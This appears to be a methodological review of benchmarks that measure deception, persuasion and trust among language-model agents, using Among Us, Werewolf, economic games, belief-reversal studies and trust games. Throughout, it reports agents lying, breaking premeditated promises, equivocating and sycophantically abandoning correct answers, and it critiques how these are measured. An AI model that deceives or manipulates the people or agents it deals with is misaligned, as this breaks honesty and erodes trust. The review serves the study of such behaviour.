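In the game Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or two impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency, the survivors meet to talk and vote on whom to eject. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) builds a benchmark on a text version of this game to find out whether impostors win by deceiving the crew. The benchmark covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games. In 1,920 of these games, one model played every role. In the rest, one model played the crew and another played the impostors.

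At each meeting, every living agent privately reported the probability that each of the other players was an impostor, once before anyone spoke and again just before the vote. Mirakhor defines an impostor's deceptive efficacy as the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it from the first report to the second. If their average suspicion rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the impostor scores −0.1.

When one model played every role, average deceptive efficacy was negative for all 21 models, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005. The impostors still won 26% of these games. They won about 7% of games with one impostor and 45% of games with two.

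In the games between different models, crew ratings based on wins correlated strongly (0.81) with how accurately a model identified impostors. Impostor ratings correlated only weakly (0.22) with deceptive efficacy, and more strongly (0.47) with a measure that combines kills and survival. Two other rating systems gave similar results. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving until time ran out, without deceiving anyone, and that ratings based on wins cannot measure deception.

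An impostor can win without misleading anyone, so a win is poor evidence of deception. There is weaker support for the claim that the ratings don't reflect deception at all. With 20 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. In the games where one model played every role, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.65 between impostors' win rate and deceptive efficacy. That correlation isn't clear evidence of skilful lying either, because a model that is bad at spotting impostors will be slow to suspect its own copies and will also let them win.

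Impostors with a negative average may also have deceived others in some meetings. The model with the highest average, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, scored −0.005 over 311 observations, with a standard deviation of 0.150. With that much spread around an average near zero, suspicion must have fallen in many individual meetings.

A more basic problem is that the change in suspicion reflects everything said at the meeting, including what the crewmates said. Suppose a witness reports seeing the impostor near the body, and the impostor responds with a false alibi. Suspicion rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but would have risen to 0.7 if the impostor had stayed silent. The impostor's deceptive efficacy is then −0.2, even though the lie reduced suspicion by 0.3 relative to silence. To measure the effect of the lie, the experimenter could show copies of the crewmates the same discussion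 without the impostor's messages, and compare their suspicion with that of the crewmates who saw the full discussion.

The simulator also helped both sides. It gave each impostor a choice of three lies that fitted the map and the state of play, and rejected speeches in which an impostor confessed. It checked players' claims about their past locations against its logs, and could insert the label "LIE DETECTED" into a listener's prompt. That label probably makes an impostor look more suspicious, however well it argued. The negative scores therefore describe the models in this game, and might not hold where listeners have to catch lies unaided.

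### Evidence of what the speaker believed

The experimenter tells an impostor its role in its instructions, and so knows that it is lying if it denies being an impostor. For most other statements, such as claims about where someone was or whom the speaker suspects, the experimenter needs separate evidence of what the speaker believes.

In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), agents played Werewolf in groups of eight. After each statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive and named the type of any deception, such as omission or fabrication. The other players privately judged the same statement, and the researchers scored these judgements against the speaker's label.

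Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), but villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 107 of their 150 deceptive (71%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. Since almost any statement leaves something out, an agent that takes the definition of omission literally could label nearly everything it says deceptive. The labels may therefore be sincere but useless for separating liars from honest players.

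Using these labels as the truth also makes the players seem better at detecting lies than they were. When players judged a statement deceptive, the speaker's label agreed 71% to 73% of the time. But speakers had labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, so a player who picked statements at random would have done almost as well. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper is inconsistent. In the abstract, there are 7,320 statements and werewolves were deceptive in 31% of turns, but the breakdown by role covers 324 statements and the breakdown by type of deception covers 710.

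Researchers can also use the game's own records instead of self-reports. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 play 270 matches of a game similar to Among Us, each with five crew members and one impostor. The agents saw images of their surroundings as well as text. Afterwards, a language model split each message into separate claims, such as "I was in Storage", and an ordinary program compared each claim with the log of where everyone had been. A person checked 200 claims and agreed with the result on 199.

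The crew's checkable claims about locations and sightings were false 15.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for all of the impostors' checkable claims. The two rates cover somewhat different sets of claims, but they are close enough that a false statement is weak evidence of a lie. If impostors misremember as often as crew members do, about two thirds of their false claims are mistakes. A crew member who thinks the other five players are equally likely to be the impostor, and then catches one of them in a false claim, should raise the probability that this player is the impostor from 20% to only about 27%.

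In one published example, a crew member reported seeing a player who was already dead, and in another, an impostor made the same false claim. Yuan and colleagues classify the first as hallucination and the second as deception. These labels may well be right, but they base them on the speakers' roles, because the log contains no evidence about what either speaker believed.

Some statements are also too vague to check against a log. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us played by Llama 3.2. Deceptive speech was mainly equivocation (vague or hedged statements that the speaker could later defend), and outright falsehoods were rare. Equivocation became more common under social pressure but had no reliable link to winning. A count of false claims would miss most of this behaviour. These results are compatible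 with Yuan and colleagues' finding that impostors' false claims almost always flatly contradicted the log and were rarely near-misses, because Yuan and colleagues' program does not score statements that can't be checked against the log.

### Intentions stated before a promise

A promise can be a lie even before anyone can check whether it was kept. Suppose Ben promises on the second morning to vote against Finn. He is lying if he does not intend to do it. If he does intend to and later changes his mind, he has broken the promise but was not lying when he made it.

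Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to separate these cases by recording the intention first. Groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played six economic games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately stated what it planned to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose an action after hearing all of them. This produced about 126,000 observations, each of one agent in one round. The researchers call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan differed from what it announced and it then followed the plan.

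In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap one and only 2 if all order the expensive one. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, and almost all of these breaches were premeditated. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one, GPT-5.2 broke 29.2% of its announcements, but only 4.5% of these breaches were premeditated. In most of the others, the agent had announced what it planned to do and then acted differently. If broken announcements alone had been counted, both games would have looked like evidence of lying.

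No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke none of its announcements in a game that rewards everyone according to the group's lowest effort, but it broke 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama's rate ranged from about 10% to 98.6%. A model's deception rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which game produced it.

The private plan has two weaknesses as evidence of intention. The prompt had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the answers should differ. The engine also showed each agent its own plan before the announcement and before the final choice, so some agents may have followed the plan to be consistent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is a self-report and may not reflect the process that produced the action. An experimenter could put the planning question to a copy of the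 agent, as in MafiaScope, and compare the results with and without a visible plan.

The study has less evidence about the listeners. After each round, the agents rated their trust in each other from 1 (lowest) to 5, but nobody asked them what they expected the others to do. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama-only groups broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned almost the maximum for the group, and their average trust in each other was 1.07. Their false announcements probably misled hardly anyone.

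Listeners' losses are not reliable evidence of false beliefs either. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the same game, it earned 0.02 points a round, while they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments and that the Claude agents exploited this. But the Claude agents' deception rate in these games was only 14%. The payoffs imply that they ordered the expensive dish in almost every round, and that Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. So when Llama ordered the cheap dish, the other diners had usually announced truthfully that they would order the expensive one. The explanation is more plausible for the games with four GPT-5.2 agents, whose deception rate was 79%, although Llama lost less there. Asking Llama what it expected each diner to order would show in which rounds it held a false belief.

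Agents can also mislead through their actions. In *Lies We Can See*, which sets Among Us in the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, impostors pretended to do tasks, walked away from their victims and reported the bodies of players they had killed. They attached private one-line notes explaining their purpose to actions such as moving and killing. These notes are self-reports, like the plans in the economic games, but they help distinguish an impostor that is pretending to work from one that is standing near a task. Votes in Werewolf can also mislead. If Finn is certain to be voted out, Ben may vote against him to look innocent, and asking Ben privately before the vote could reveal that reason.

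### When a measurement error changes the verdict

An experimenter who measures a speaker's belief incorrectly may record an honest mistake as a lie, or a lie as an honest mistake. Suppose Dan wrongly accuses Cleo because he gives her a 0.6 probability of being a werewolf. If his private answer happens to be 0.4, the experimenter will record a lie. Now suppose Ben makes the same accusation, knowing it is false, and stays in character when asked privately. If he says 0.7, the experimenter will record an honest mistake.

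Such errors matter most when lies are rare. Suppose players make 100 false accusations, of which 80 are mistakes and 20 are lies, and the private question misclassifies 10% of each. The experimenter will record 18 real lies and 8 mistakes as lies, so almost a third of the 26 recorded lies are really mistakes. If half the liars also stay in character, the recorded total will be 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20 even though it omits half the real lies and includes 8 mistakes.

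Several precautions reduce these errors. The experimenter should ask about the agent's exact claim before the agent makes it, because an agent questioned afterwards may justify what it has just said. Asking several copies of the agent helps with cases like Dan's. If their answers fall on both sides of 0.5, it is safer to record the statement as undetermined than to force it into one category. Asking more copies doesn't help with Ben, since every copy may stay in character. With an open model, an activation probe can provide a second estimate of the agent's belief, though probes often fail on kinds of lie that were not in their training data.

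Hidden-role games also let the experimenter estimate how often liars go undetected. A werewolf's instructions name its partner, so Ben, a werewolf, must know that Cleo is a villager. The share of werewolves who privately claim to suspect a villager directly estimates how often this kind of lie would pass as a mistake. Villagers are harder to check, because no record shows how strongly Dan suspects Cleo. The experimenter can ask villagers about facts in their own instructions, such as their role, but they will probably answer those questions more reliably than questions about whom they suspect. If so, the resulting error rate will be too low, and some sincere accusations will still count as lies.

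## Beliefs in persuasion benchmarks

Persuasion benchmarks measure how far a message changes the listener's belief, whether or not the speaker is sincere. In the standard design, the experimenter asks an agent (the target) a question, shows it an argument for a different answer, and asks again. Some benchmarks give many persuaders the same target to find which model is most persuasive. Others show many targets the same arguments to find which model is most easily persuaded.

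### How the score changes the result

Suppose Ben defends himself in a Werewolf game. His speech lowers Ada's probability that he is a werewolf from 0.55 to 0.45 and Eve's from 0.95 to 0.55.

| Score | Ada (0.55 to 0.45) | Eve (0.95 to 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reversal (crossing 0.5) | Yes | No |
| Fall in probability | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Fall as a share of the largest possible fall | 0.18 | 0.42 |
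| Fall in log-odds | 0.40 | 2.74 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.005 | 0.119 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. If *P* is the belief before the argument, *Q* the belief afterwards and *M* the average of the two, it is

½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*).

For Eve, *P* is (0.95, 0.05), *Q* is (0.55, 0.45) and *M* is (0.75, 0.25), so the divergence is half of 0.144 plus half of 0.094, or 0.119. The divergence can range from 0 to 0.69.

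By the reversal score, Ben persuaded Ada but not Eve. Every other score ranks Eve's change as larger. The fall in her probability is four times Ada's, and the divergence is 24 times Ada's. The appropriate score depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If villagers vote against anyone they consider more likely than not to be a werewolf, Ben's speech saved him from Ada's vote but not from Eve's. If they vote against him only when their probability is above 0.75, the speech saved him from Eve's vote, and Ada would not have voted against him even without it.

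Reversals near 0.5 also happen easily by chance. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, repeated reports had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If Ada's answers vary that much around 0.55, about three in ten will fall below 0.5 even if Ben says nothing. Two of her answers will differ by 0.11 on average, slightly more than the change in the table.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) uses the divergence to score models that argued about tweets on the war in Ukraine. The divergence does not record whether a probability rose or fell, so Eve would also score 0.119 if Ben's speech had backfired and raised her probability from 0.55 to 0.95. This is a drawback in Roy's experiment because the persuaders could argue for or against each tweet. An earlier benchmark that Roy describes solves this problem by adding a plus or minus sign.

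Roy measured each belief with five differently worded questions and rescaled the five scores to add up to 1 before comparing them. If all five scales run from disbelief to belief, as the description implies, the rescaling can erase a change in belief. For example, if a target's score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 on every question, all five rescaled scores are 0.2 both before and after the drop, so the divergence is zero.

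The choice of benchmark can also change which model looks most persuasive. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) tested the same fifteen models with nine published methods, and seven different models ranked first under at least one method. The rankings from the eight reliable methods had an average correlation of only 0.25 with each other. The type of task seemed to matter more than the type of score, although eight methods are too few to be sure. Rankings from the five ordinary persuasion tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.03 for the three manipulation tasks.

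Some models refuse to manipulate, and a refusal scores zero, so a low score on a persuasion task is poor evidence that a model can't persuade. When asked to support false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. The paragraphs that supported the claim convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. GPT-5.6 Sol may have supported only the more plausible claims, so 91% could overstate its ability.

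### Reversals in six models

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six target models on 1,236 yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, all of which GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. Each target read up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers repeated the question privately. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the target had switched from the right answer to the wrong one by the fourth message.

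| Target | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.0% | 57.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1% | 71.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.3% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 95.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% |

These models are all old. The larger Qwen model had a higher reversal rate than the smaller one on two of the three question sets. The researchers also tried six strategies, such as citing statistics, attributing the message to an authority, or instructing the target that it had low self-esteem. None worked best on every model. The low self-esteem instruction raised GPT-4o mini's reversal rate by 19 points on average, while attributing the message to an authority lowered Mistral's rate on general facts from 91% to 73%.

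Random variation can't explain rates above 90%, but it might explain some of the lower ones. The baseline condition also contained persuasive messages, so the study doesn't show how often the targets would have changed their answers without any. If one reversal was enough to end the test, as the reported "end turns" suggest, each target had four chances to reverse by accident on each question. With a 5% chance at each check, a target would reverse on 19% of questions, more than GPT-4o mini did on two sets of questions.

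When the targets had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 along with each answer, average resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Under the baseline messages, Qwen 2.5 7B's reversal rate on hate speech rose from 39% to 95%, but Mistral's on general facts fell from 91% to 55%. The researchers suggest that stating confidence may expose hidden uncertainty or make it harder to keep to an answer. If they asked for confidence only in the private checks, the request could not have affected the conversation, and the difference would come from how the target answered the check. Either way, experimenters who add a confidence question can't assume that the reversal rate will stay the same.

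Huang, Kwak and An acknowledge that yes/no answers miss smaller shifts in belief. This limitation is serious for questions where a capable model was nearly certain, because a target like Eve would count as completely resistant. They read each answer from the probability of its first token, so they could also have reported changes in that probability, although next-token probabilities have problems too.

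### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers often use language models as the targets of persuasion because experiments on people are slow and expensive. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models took the role of the original poster, read one reply at a time and judged whether it had changed their view.

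Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o mini was right 54% of the time, and GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, was right 59% of the time. The models' Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.18.

The deltas may account for some of the disagreement. A poster may not have read the other reply, or may have changed their mind later in the thread, and a delta is a public statement rather than a private answer. The study also doesn't test how well other people can predict deltas from the same replies, so 59% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. But the models agreed with each other more than with the posters (0.19 to 0.55), so they seem to share habits that people don't have. For example, they favoured replies that shared more vocabulary with the original post, whereas people favoured replies that introduced something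 new.

Framing had a larger effect than the choice of model. All eight models predicted fewer changes of mind when the researchers asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers than when they answered in the first person. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80% of replies successful in the first person and 20% in the third. Its total error rate hardly changed (46% and 47%), because it wrongly predicted success less often but wrongly predicted failure more often. Chen and colleagues think a model that faces an argument directly is more likely to concede, which would be a form of sycophancy. A benchmark that used this model as its target could show that most arguments succeed or that most fail, depending on whether the prompt used the first or third person.

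This experiment tests whether models can predict a particular person's change of mind, not whether the models' own beliefs change. Using a model as the target can still help compare persuaders. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model as the target in two of their methods, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. But agreement between two model targets doesn't show that people would respond the same way, and no model in the Reddit study was accurate enough to estimate how many people an argument would persuade.

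### Other reasons for a changed answer

Suppose Finn accuses Cleo, and Ada's main suspect changes from Ben to Cleo. Finn's reasoning may have convinced her, but the change could have other explanations.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation: Ada was unsure and might have named Cleo anyway | No-argument arm: ask copies of Ada twice with nothing in between | The copies change their answers just as often |
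| Politeness: Ada gives way to anyone who disagrees | Irrelevant-argument arm: Finn accuses Cleo just as firmly, but for reasons unrelated to the game | Ada changes her answer just as often |
| Repetition: Ada names whoever the last message named | Delayed retest: reword the question and ask it after several unrelated exchanges | Ada goes back to Ben |
| New evidence: Finn mentioned a fact that Ada had missed | Fresh-context retest: give the fact as a neutral note to a copy that never heard Finn | The copy changes its answer just as often |
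| Real change of belief | Consequential decision: have Ada vote or bet on who is guilty | Ada's choice changes along with her answer |

These explanations can overlap. New evidence is a good reason to change a belief, so a positive result in the fresh-context retest means only that the fact, rather than Finn's rhetoric, persuaded Ada. The new context has to include that fact because the argument did not change the model's weights and so has no effect in an empty conversation.

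The experimenter can estimate each contribution by subtraction. Suppose 50 of 100 copies of Ada switch to Cleo after Finn's real speech, 30 after the irrelevant speech and 10 after no speech. Then random variation accounts for about 10 of the 50 switches, being told to suspect Cleo accounts for another 20 (30 − 10), and Finn's reasons account for the last 20 (50 − 30).

### Changes without an argument

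Including a no-argument arm can change a study's conclusion. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their stance on controversial claims before a persuasive message, just after it, and after eight unrelated questions and answers. With five persuasion tactics, GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance and kept the new one in 63% to 69% of trials. But it also did so in 52% of trials in a baseline without the tactics, so the tactics added at most 18 points. For Mistral Nemo, the rates were 42% to 46% with the tactics and 33% without. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rates with the tactics, at 66% to 81%, but its baseline was 87%. Without the baseline, Llama would have looked like the most persuadable of the three models, even though the tactics made its lasting changes less common.

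Experiments on people can use the same control. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), some participants took a quiz alone and others took it with a persuader. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants were 15 points less accurate than those who took the quiz alone.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested disagreement separately from the answer that usually comes with it. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-up messages.

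| Follow-up message | Right answers that became wrong (out of 119) |
|---|---|
| Answer again, and change only if sure of a mistake | 5 |
| "Again, briefly" | 12 |
| Agreement with the answer | 8 |
| Disagreement, with no other answer suggested | 71 |
| Disagreement plus a wrong answer | 30 |
| A wrong answer, stated plainly | 77 |

These messages contained no argument, yet a plain statement of a wrong answer overturned 65% of the model's right answers. A persuasive argument would have to overturn more than that before its reasoning could be given any credit. The model also adopted a plainly stated right answer in 57 of the 81 cases (70%) where it had been wrong. It accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones, which looks more like copying than weighing evidence. Other models were more stable. Phi-4, for example, lost only 8 right answers when the user disagreed and suggested a wrong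 one.

The no-argument arm is just as important for interpreting changes in confidence. When the user disagreed and gave a wrong answer, Qwen's stated confidence fell by 0.17 on average. It fell by 0.10 in the no-argument arm, where the user only asked it to answer again, so the content of the challenge accounted for less than half of the fall. Other measures of confidence gave different results. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answer rose slightly after the challenge, while the probability it gave to its answer being true fell by 0.26.

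### Arguments without social pressure

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the target reads an argument but nobody disagrees with the target. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it read a passage introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice. The passage changed the answer 17.5% of the time for Qwen3.5 35B, 23.4% for GPT-5.1 and 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. These models answered with reasoning turned off, so they may change their answers less often in normal use.

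A large effect can therefore remain without social pressure, but the quality of the argument may not be the cause. One-sentence passages worked about as well as ten-sentence ones (48% and 50% on average), and every passage supported a particular wrong option, so naming that option may explain much of the effect. Telling the model that it had written the passage itself in an earlier session added 7 points on average, although the reasoning was identical.

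The rate also varied with the subject of the question. Averaged over all the models, it was 21% for elementary mathematics and 81% for moral disputes. Models seem to resist persuasion better when they can check the answer, so a benchmark of contested questions will show more persuasion than one of mathematics problems.

### Lasting and consequential changes

Rewording the question is a simple way to test whether a model is only repeating what it was told. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), models tried to convince each other of false facts, and every model's success rate fell when the researchers paraphrased the question afterwards. Some of the apparent persuasion therefore depended on the question's wording.

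The ranking of two methods of persuasion can also depend on whether a study counts every change of answer or checks only the final one. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o made a correct clinical decision and then faced the same kind of pressure for ten turns. Simple disagreement changed the most decisions (22.7%), but the model usually returned to its original answer soon afterwards. Naming a specific wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but those changes lasted longer and led to the lowest final accuracy, 84.1%.

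Most of the effect of persuasion on people can fade over several months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with AI initially moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but only 1.9 points remained 5 to 10 months later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A delay before asking an agent again isn't comparable, because the argument usually stays in the agent's context, where it can reread it. A delay of eight unrelated questions tests whether the agent was repeating the last message, but not whether it would remember the argument.

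The same study of people also measured real donations to charity. AI persuaders raised more money than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Models' decisions may also change less than their stated beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases when the persuader provided relevant information. Its behaviour changed in about 41% of cases with the most effective persuasion technique, and this rate varied little between techniques. Some of the stated changes may have been superficial, and others sincere but too small to change a decision.

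A consequential decision is evidence of what an agent believes only if it depends on the disputed claim. Jeong and colleagues had agents do web research on an unrelated topic after the persuasion stage. Agents that had read a persuasive message took 56% longer than agents that had read a neutral one in a conversation of the same length (96 seconds compared with 61). The increase appeared whether or not an agent had changed its stance, and agents with no earlier conversation also took longer than the neutral group, at 83 seconds. The difference is therefore weak evidence of whether the agents believed the message. Ada's vote would be a better test of whether she believes Finn's accusation, as long as she isn't just voting with the majority.

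## Beliefs in cooperation and trust experiments

Experiments on cooperation usually report how often agents cooperate. Like votes and bets, that rate is hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows what the agents believe.

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare, which either can do alone. Suppose each earns 4 points if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts the stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts a hare earns 3 whatever the other does. If Ada thinks Cleo will hunt the stag with probability *p*, hunting the stag has an expected value of 4*p* for Ada. That is more than the 3 points from hunting a hare only if *p* > 0.75.

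If Ada hunts the hare and privately reports a probability of 0.4 that Cleo will hunt the stag, distrust is enough to explain her choice, since hunting the stag would earn her only 1.6 points on average. If she reports 0.9 and still hunts the hare, she gives up an average of 0.6 points, so distrust can't be the reason. She may dislike risk, care more about beating Cleo than about earning points, or fail to use her belief when she chooses.

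A distrustful agent may cooperate after seeing Cleo's record or talking to her, but neither would help an agent that already puts the probability of her cooperating at 0.9. For that agent, the experimenter could state the goal more clearly, raise the payoff for a joint hunt, or have Ada compare the expected payoffs before choosing. The experimenter could also swap the names of the options, since a preference for the letter A caused some of the payoff losses in Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games.

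An experimenter can score such choices by checking whether each action is a best response to the agent's stated belief, as *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does. But this check treats small and large losses alike. Hunting the hare lowers Ada's expected payoff by 0.04 points when her stated belief is 0.76 and by 0.96 points when it is 0.99, so the experimenter should also report the belief-action gap.

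The experimenter can also supply the belief. If Ada switches to hunting the stag after reading that Cleo hunts it nine times in ten, she probably avoided it before because she doubted that Cleo would hunt it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses this kind of test in repeated games. But its prompt also spells out a cooperative plan, including when to retaliate and when to forgive, so an agent that passes may just be following instructions.

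An agent also has to predict accurately how often its partners cooperate, not only which ones cooperate more often. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), people who told an AI agent that they would cooperate then defected 27.6% of the time. A stag hunt partner that kept its word equally often would cooperate 72.4% of the time, slightly too rarely for Ada to hunt the stag. The study scores models' predictions both by how well they rank cooperative and uncooperative rounds and by how far the average prediction is from the actual rate of cooperation. The second score is essential here because a model that gives reliable partners a 0.95 chance of cooperating and unreliable ones 0.8 ranks them perfectly but would hunt the stag with both.

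### Trust and cooperation in other games

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so trust alone can't explain cooperation. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection to fear in the stag hunt, and to both fear and greed in the prisoner's dilemma. If the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can earn more because the partner may return it later. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions. Trust might explain its cooperation with a fixed partner, but it had much less to gain from cooperating when partners changed. It may have been generous or have chosen whichever option looked cooperative.

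In the Snowdrift game, trust can reduce cooperation. *Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) used a version in which both players gain $3 if at least one of them cooperates. Cooperating costs $1.50, which the players split if both cooperate. If Ada believes Cleo will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects to earn 1.5 + 0.75*p* dollars by cooperating and 3*p* dollars by not cooperating. She does better by cooperating only if *p* is below two thirds.

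In one study, researchers told three open models what share of the community thought cooperating was good. As this share rose, the models generally cooperated less, apparently because they treated it as a forecast of the partner's choice. When the prompt added that the user also cared about conforming to the community and being self-consistent, cooperation generally rose with the share instead, because the prompt had changed the agent's assigned goals.

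Trust games have a similar ambiguity. The sender receives $10 and chooses how much to pass on, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If Ada expects the receiver to return a share *f* of the tripled money, she expects 3*f* dollars back for each dollar she sends, so she expects to profit from sending only if *f* is above one third. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) uses the amount sent as a measure of trust but notes that altruism also affects that amount.

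### What agents say about trust and how they play

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether a model's beliefs about how people play the Trust Game match how it plays when role-playing those people. They asked three models, in three ways, how attributes such as age, education and openness to experience affect trust. In the first, the models ranked the values of an attribute, such as four age groups, by how trusting people are. In the second, they did this ranking after being given the rules of the game. In the third, they estimated how many dollars each group would send on average and how much the amounts would vary.

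Each model then played the sender as 50 different personas. The researchers compared the predicted order of the groups with the order of the average amounts sent, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the median over nine attributes.

| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
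| Trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Giving the rules did not help. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking about dollars produces more accurate rankings, but by these medians, Gemma was the only model for which it was clearly more accurate than asking about trust with the same rules. Asking about dollars also made the models overestimate, by more than 50 percentage points, how much of the variation in amounts openness would explain.

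The correlations are also noisy. A random ranking gets a perfect score half the time for citizenship, which has only two values, and one time in six for an attribute with three. Family structure has six values, with about eight personas for each.

The researchers next put beliefs about the attributes into the playing prompt, giving some agents the model's own stated rankings and others slightly or heavily altered rankings. The scores measure how closely play followed the rankings in the prompt, or the model's own rankings where the prompt contained none.

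| Rankings in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Seeing their own beliefs made the Llama models more consistent and Gemma less so, while imposed beliefs mostly failed to control how the models played. If the Llama models had simply followed whatever ranking they read, altered rankings should have worked as well as their own. Chance probably also affected the results, since there is no obvious reason for Llama 8B to follow a heavily altered ranking better than a slightly altered one. The published example of the prompt is also faulty because it replaces the family structures with numbers, as in "1s are more interpersonal trusting than 2s", which an agent could not apply to its persona.

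In the individual-level test, a model playing one persona forecast how much it would send in each of six rounds. The receiver followed a fixed rule, returning at most $1, $3 or $5. The forecasts were generally less accurate for later rounds, except for Llama 8B with the two more generous receivers. Part of the error may arise because the forecasting prompt described the receiver's rule, while the published playing prompt contains only the history of earlier rounds.

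An agent can also make a poor decision given its own belief. One agent correctly noted that its partner always returned $1, yet planned to send $3 in the second and third rounds, losing $2 each time. It explained the third-round payment as a way to limit its losses.

The study shows that a model's description of how a kind of person behaves doesn't reliably predict how the model will play that person. It doesn't separate distrust from a lack of generosity, because none of its scores uses what the sender expected to get back. An experimenter could measure that expectation by asking a copy of the sender how much the receiver would return from $5.

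### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

An agent that predicts its partner correctly may still not use the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind. They measure the first by prediction accuracy and the second by the agent's regret compared with the best possible play against that partner.

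In the simplest test, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.05 points a round. Its actual regret was 0.97, about the same as for random play.

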